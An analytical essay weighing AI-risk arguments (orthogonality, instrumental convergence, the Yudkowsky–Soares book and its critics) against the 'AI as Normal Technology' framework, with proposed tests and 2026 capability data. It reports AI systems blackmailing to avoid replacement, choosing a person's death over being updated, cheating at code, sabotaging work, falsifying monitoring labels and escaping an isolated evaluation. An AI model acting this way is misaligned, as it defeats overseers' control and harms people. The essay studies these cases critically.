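The theory draws on two ideas that Bostrom named and defined in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, orthogonality, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any ultimate goal. A machine could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes an imaginary alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip. People who don't value paperclips for their own sake would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, so skill at planning doesn't depend on valuing the goal for its own sake.

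If orthogonality is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it, but orthogonality doesn't show which goals training makes likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises a formulation that can mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that all of them are about equally likely. The first doesn't imply the second. Almost any sentence could open a letter, for example, but most letters open with a greeting. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the two claims separate. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement, they say that a superintelligence could in principle have any goal, and that current methods can lead to a huge variety of goals in practice. The claim about current methods is the one that needs evidence.

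Instrumental convergence is the idea that some steps are useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these steps to stopping for fuel, which nearly all drivers have to do whatever their destination. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep running, to stop people from changing its goal, and to gather resources. Unlike orthogonality, instrumental convergence lets people predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its ultimate goal.

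Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence requires a goal that extends into the future, so an AI that cares only about finishing its current answer has no reason to survive afterwards. He also allows that an agent may choose to change its own goals, for instance to win the trust of possible partners. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the idea also requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A second backup computer might raise an AI's chance of success from 99.98% to 99.99%, but it isn't obvious that the AI would fight anyone for it.

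Bostrom also disliked the word "drives", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for these tendencies in 2008. People fill in tax returns because of what happens if they don't, and nobody would call that a drive. The distinction affects how to interpret experiments. An AI's resistance to shutdown would be instrumental convergence if the AI had worked out that shutdown would defeat its goal, but not if it had picked up a fear of death from human writing.

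### The charge against the book

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the best-known case that nobody can test this theory, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and say that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

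They also object to how the book argues. Its main chapter on misalignment (AI having goals its developers didn't intend) contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no research on real AI. A LessWrong commenter writing as S.K. replies that the metaphors are an unfortunate quirk, and restates the argument of most chapters in a sentence or so each. This is a fair answer to the complaint about style, but the restated argument still lacks a measure of how far an AI's goals will differ from the intended ones.

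A more serious charge is accommodation, which means reconciling a theory with facts it didn't predict. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, and later said their theory had been compatible with both all along. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, when the cookies are compatible with such a plan but aren't evidence of it.

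The comparison is good on that point, but it is unfair because we know a lot about our colleagues, and nobody has repeatedly trained them to seem generous. Developers do train AI to seem friendly, so Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat friendliness as weak evidence and misbehaviour as more informative.

They can't count misbehaviour in their favour, though, unless its absence would have counted against them. Suppose their theory gives a 90% chance of stress tests finding serious misbehaviour in leading models, and a rival theory gives 60%. Finding it would multiply the odds of their theory against the rival by 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). Finding none would divide those odds by four (0.4 / 0.1). In the supplement's discussion of friendly behaviour, they don't say what behaviour from a current AI would lower their confidence.

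The same question applies to their critics. Someone who expects superintelligence to be safe is also predicting something nobody has seen, and may agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about nearly everything next year's models will do.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Barnett and colleagues replied that logical arguments count as evidence too. If a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might too. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but the book makes a much stronger claim, that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". S.K. points out that a 20% chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build superintelligence. A much more modest theory could therefore support the same policy and would be easier to defend.

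### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident, mostly from 2025, in which AI systems schemed or blackmailed in tests, chose a person's death over being updated, cheated at programming, made antisemitic statements, flattered users, or fed their delusions. They say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things, so the incidents fit "human drives" better. They add that such behaviour is rare in both AI systems and people.

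The origin of the behaviour gives their reading some support. *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a newsletter's account of Anthropic's research, reports that the blackmail originated in the initial training, when a model learns to predict text, and not in faulty rewards later on. The company's usual later training consisted of chats and didn't cover situations where the AI uses tools to act. Friendliness in conversation did not carry over to action, much as the book's hard core implies.

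The theory that AI systems have human drives is also easy to satisfy. People are kind, cruel, honest and deceitful, so almost any behaviour fits it, just as Adler's followers could fit almost any behaviour to his theory. Only behaviour that people rarely show could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention conversations between AI systems that turn into strange gibberish, and bad prose by GPT-5 that other models judge delightful. S.K. adds an obsession with spirals in several models. These oddities fit alien drives better, although they might be harmless quirks that reveal little about goals.

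Human-like goals wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, so refuting the alien-goals theory would leave other reasons for concern. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that a single person who became superintelligent would bring a high risk of disaster, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the power such systems confer, whoever controls them. For example, an obedient superintelligence could help a small group design a devastating virus.

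### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

A prediction can be vague about the steps and still be right about the result, as in Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. This gap implies odds of about a hundred to one in Stockfish's favor against the best human player.

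People can bet on Stockfish confidently because it has played a huge number of games and its programmers built it to win them. A superintelligence has no such record, and the theory's main claim is that we don't know what it will want. The chess analogy supports the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, but not the claim that there would be a conflict, which Barnett and colleagues dispute.

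Chess ratings also predict how weak players will do, so people could test the rating system long before any program beat a champion. A comparable theory of AI goals would predict how often a weak model departs from its training as its situation becomes less familiar.

### Predictions that came before the evidence

In his 2012 paper, published when no AI could hold a sensible conversation, Bostrom predicted that sufficiently intelligent agents, even with very different goals, would tend to preserve themselves and resist changes to their goals. By 2025, models from several developers had behaved in roughly this way in tests that used fictional scenarios. Bostrom deserves credit for identifying this kind of behaviour years in advance, as does Omohundro, whose earlier papers he cites. The explanations that Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics gave after the tests do not earn the same credit.

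Bostrom's prediction deserves limited credit, because he gave no date or frequency and was writing mainly about superintelligence. The researchers were also looking for the behaviour. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. The prediction may even have helped produce the evidence, as in Popper's Oedipus effect, because language models learn from text that includes decades of stories and essays about machines that refuse to be switched off.

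Bostrom also expected agents to recognise these reasons more often as they became more intelligent, so if nothing else changed, newer models should resist replacement more. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, but no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same test. However, Anthropic had trained its models against this behaviour. Omohundro predicted his drives only "unless explicitly counteracted", so the result doesn't refute him. It does suggest that developers can counteract such drives in models this capable, at least on a known test.

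Yudkowsky made one forecast in 2025 before the outcome was known. S.K. quotes him as seeing a decent chance that companies would eventually control AI-induced psychosis with patches that push the weirdness "further from view". But people who think AI is easy to correct also expect the patches to work. They disagree with Yudkowsky about whether a patch changes the AI's goals or only hides them.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

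Much of the dispute is about how well training carries over to situations unlike those in the training data. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison with evolution because evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it too. S.K. replies that societies have had less success discouraging extramarital sex. Fine control over a network helps developers get the behaviour they want during training, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that behaviour in other situations.

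The argument about having only one try depends on the same thing. Barnett and colleagues observe that there are many levels of power between a helpless system and one that could take over the world, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle. They expect developers to find and fix problems as AI passes through those levels. This will work if fixes for weaker systems still hold in stronger ones. S.K. doubts they will, because an AI that knows it can't take over has no reason to try, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do with more power.

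Researchers have begun to study how well training carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account of Anthropic's work. When they trained a model on cases resembling the test of fictional dilemmas, its score on that test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits didn't. They then trained a model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the user, not the AI, had faced the temptation in training. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, which fits the idea that models learn their conduct partly from text.

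Anthropic also published case studies in 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. The table compares these observations with what each theory implies. Neither side published these implications in advance, so the middle columns are reconstructed from their arguments.

| Observation | If drives are alien | If drives are human-like and correctable | Which it favours |
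|---|---|---|---|
| Models blackmail to avoid replacement in fictional tests (2025) | Expected | Expected, since people and fictional characters do this | Neither |
| Most users find AI helpful most of the time | Expected, since training selects for it | Expected | Neither, or slightly human-like |
| Models show habits that people rarely have | Expected | Surprising | Alien |
| Newer Claude models get perfect scores on the blackmail test | Possible, since Anthropic trained against the behaviour | Expected | Slightly human-like |
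| Advising users improves a model's own conduct (Kutasov and colleagues) | Somewhat surprising | Expected | Human-like |
| Training on cases like the test doesn't improve separate audits (Kutasov and colleagues) | Expected | Somewhat surprising | Alien |
| Models sabotage work and assist fraud in case studies (2026) | Expected | Expected occasionally | Neither without knowing how often |

The dramatic incidents, which both sides argue about most, do little to separate the theories. The results on how training carries over are more useful, though so far mixed. They support the first claim in the book's hard core, that present methods don't *reliably* produce the intended goals, but count against the stronger claim that training can shape only an AI's outward behaviour in familiar situations. None of these results tests whether an AI with unintended goals would kill everyone, or whether a method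 that works on today's models would fail on a superintelligence.

### Results that would separate the theories

Nielsen thinks informed people disagree about these dangers mainly because some are more willing than others to trust simple models and informal arguments. He compares the debate to early climate science, in which Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström used different simple models and reached opposite conclusions about whether people could warm the climate. Arrhenius was right, but scientists had no satisfactory models until the 1950s and 1960s, and it took decades of further observation to settle the question and produce the present consensus.

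Researchers could help separate alien drives from human ones by training two otherwise similar models, one of them without any stories or essays about machines that resist control, and giving both the same long-term tasks. If only the model trained on such material resisted replacement, it was probably imitating that material. If both resisted, and did so more often when replacement threatened their tasks, that would be much better evidence for instrumental convergence than the tests of 2025.

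To test the book's central claim, outside researchers could write a set of unfamiliar situations, including some that give the AI new powers, and keep them secret from developers. They could then compare how often each new model misbehaves in those situations and in familiar ones. If the gap kept shrinking as models became more capable, even when they had no sign that anyone was testing them, Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident. If the gap grew, Barnett and colleagues should become less confident. Supporters of the book could still answer that no result from before superintelligence is evidence about what happens after it, but then they could not use the incidents of 2025 as evidence either.

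## AI as normal technology: the sceptical framework under the same tests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical framework in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They reject both the fear of a hostile superintelligence and the hope of a benevolent one. They want people to treat AI like other powerful technologies, including electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal". The title is meant as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice about how to handle it. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

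### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from research to economic change into four stages. The software examples come from slides for a talk, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*:

| Stage | Example | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Some abilities require feedback from real use |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
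| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | People have to learn new ways of working |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations and laws have to change |

The last stage can take the longest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm done by the delay.

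A step that AI doesn't speed up can limit the whole process. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) estimates that coding was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it, and he says AI isn't shortening those parts. If so, even instantaneous coding would make engineers only 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimates for Anthropic are some evidence against this, because they imply that AI alone raised the pace of progress there to about 1.8 times its old level. If coding makes up roughly the same share of AI research, AI must have shortened other parts of the work too.

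Unreliability also slows adoption. An agent with 70% accuracy may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. A company can give the predictable agent the tasks it is good at, but it has to check everything the unpredictable one does. Narayanan's team found that, across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

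### Power and control in place of superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think "slippery concepts" such as intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They prefer to speak of capability, which is what an AI can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world. An AI may be capable of running a bank, but it has the power to do so only if it has access to the accounts.

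"AI as Normal Technology" calls superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Part of its case is that some tasks have limits no intelligence can beat. Nobody will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, for example, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too quickly. In the paper's view, people are already close to the limit in a surprising number of tasks. It also argues that learning and tools limit human performance more than biology does. We would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient world, though our brains are no better.

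These arguments may show limits on what a superintelligence could achieve, but the concept is still coherent. People can still ask whether an AI far outperforms the best human experts and investigate the limits one task at a time.

The replacement terms are somewhat easier to measure. An auditor can list the accounts, equipment and money that an AI system can use without anyone's approval. Control is harder to measure because it depends on what people would do if something went wrong. A manager who approves all of the thousand decisions an AI makes each day may be in control or may have stopped reading them. To find out, the auditor could plant twenty bad decisions and count how many the manager catches.

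An AI can also gain power that nobody meant to give it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described the following month. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that controlling AI without first aligning its goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their claim was about what real organisations could manage, so the incident counts against it even if OpenAI was careless.

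### Two risky predictions

Most of the framework's predictions cover decades, but two are easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed both predictions, so the results can support one side over the other.

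AI now seems to forecast roughly as well as human forecasters. *The AI superforecasters are here* describes a question on which two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, though agreement on one question is weak evidence of accuracy. Dan Schwarz, who runs an AI forecasting company and so has an interest in the answer, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that tournaments and prediction markets show AI to be at least competitive with human teams. Rough parity is consistent with the prediction, but AI could not improve much further without contradicting it.

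The persuasion forecast looks weaker. In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Supporters can still say that giving to charity isn't against a donor's interests, but this defence is weaker because the prediction didn't specify what would be.

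Narayanan and Kapoor also made the forecasting prediction harder to refute in their guide, where they stress that better AI improves human performance too, since AI is one of our tools. If "simple automated tools" came to include the best AI forecaster, a human team could do at least as well as it by copying its answers.

According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over. Today's agents can do many kinds of work from written instructions, so the condition is at least close to being met, though people could disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose".

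### What would divide the two camps

In July 2025, researchers from both camps spent two days at the CSET workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the teams behind the two frameworks, appeared in the magazine Asterisk later that year.

Both camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. AI's results in mathematics already make that expectation look badly wrong, but this doesn't favour either framework, because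 both camps held it.

Their real disagreements concern what comes later:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company build strong AGI in the laboratory? | No, it takes feedback from the real world | Yes, current work is leading there |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Outside bottlenecks limit the gains | Progress accelerates dramatically |
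| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Probably much more than ten years from now | Probably within ten years |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is a substantial concession, but it may take ten years to test. Sarma and colleagues suggest earlier warning signs. They would revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI could complete software projects of several weeks alone, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. The figures reported this year, about one working week and 26% at Anthropic, are below both thresholds but rising quickly.

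The camps also disagree about the present, particularly about how fast AI is spreading. That may be unusual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on a popular podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about AI risk rarely differed over current facts, but mostly over forecasts and what causes what. A dispute about how many people use AI, and for what, should be much easier to settle than those.

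### Capability and diffusion in late 2026

Sceptics have long objected that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, partly answers this objection by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators compare each result with a human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

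The best agent scored 2.5% at the start. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while its failure rate fell by only two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. A client who can't tell in advance which projects will fail may care more about the failure rate.

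The index measures capability, not how many clients have stopped hiring people or would trust an agent without checking its work. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish deployment, when people get access to a tool, from diffusion, when they change how they work. They noted in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day.

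Use has since grown, at least in some professions. In *AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, nearly half of 637 American and British scientists used AI daily, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. The framework would lead us to expect this, since faster thinking leaves more ideas waiting for experiments.

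The employment data are harder to interpret. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported by Axios in November, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people never being hired and name AI as a possible cause. AI could explain more of the recent decline than of its beginning, which it can hardly explain because the best model in April 2023 could manage only tasks of a few minutes.

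Todd found no large effects of AI on total output or employment so far, which fits slow diffusion. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal from the *AI 2027* side, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. But its supporters also expected AI to spread gradually before strong AGI, so the lack of large economic effects in 2026 barely helps to decide between the two frameworks.

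### "Models only match patterns"

A shorter sceptical formula is that language models "only match patterns". Sometimes this is a prediction that a model can solve only problems closely resembling those in its training data. Others can test that prediction by changing the rules of a familiar puzzle or by setting an unsolved problem. AI's recent proofs of long-standing conjectures count heavily against this version, because there was no solution for the models to copy.

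The claim that a model "only matches patterns" just redescribes each success when its supporters apply it afterwards. A sceptic might say that a model can't write a working program because it only matches patterns, and then, once a model has written one, that programming turned out to be mostly pattern matching. Nobody could have used the claim to predict which ability would come next. It may still be true as a loose description of how models work, since training does fit them to regularities in data. But "only" adds nothing unless the speaker can name a task for which pattern matching will never be enough.

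Narayanan's version is better. In his July keynote, he suggested that AI is far from making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries, and that it can't improve how it represents a problem while working on it. He called these hypotheses, and his team is testing AI's judgement and creativity on unpublished research problems, much as in the experiment Salvaggio describes.

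In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also makes dated predictions that could prove wrong. By his own count, sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct, but it is often fairly safe to predict that something won't happen within a year. He doubted that many people would publicly dispute his forecast of no AGI in 2026 or 2027, but Chen and colleagues soon announced that AGI had already arrived.

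### What "normal" rules out

The framework has been progressive where it separates what AI can do from what people do with it. That distinction led Narayanan's team to measure reliability, and it gave a good reason to expect benchmark scores to rise much faster than employment changes. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said this was no reason to accept their argument, which had never depended on AI's abilities levelling off.

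Narayanan and Kapoor have retreated on recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it and said their framework would hold even if it happened, though they admitted in a footnote that they would then be more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan took it seriously as something companies could achieve in the laboratory, and defended the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He also made a testable prediction that no such achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Naam's doubts about acceleration offer some support for the older position, but the change was reasonable given how much of their AI research the companies had automated.

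The word "normal" is itself a problem. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, praises "AI as normal technology" as a catchphrase but expects people to misinterpret it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also say their thesis is "almost tautological" to many readers. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) makes nearly the same claim about the opposite conclusion, that it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left if AI can do everything people can do, but better.

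If electricity and the Industrial Revolution count as normal, even an enormous change from AI could be normal. The framework does rule out a change that large within a few years, so most of its content is a claim about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, and when people asked them for scenarios of 2035 or 2045, they replied that such forecasting makes sense only within the rival worldview. Their thesis is also hard to prove wrong because part of it is advice. If AI did escape human control, they could say that society had failed to follow that advice.

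"AI as Normal Technology" could rule out these escapes without including a scenario, by stating how fast the economy would have to grow by 2035, or how much paid work AI would have to do unsupervised, before AI no longer counted as normal.
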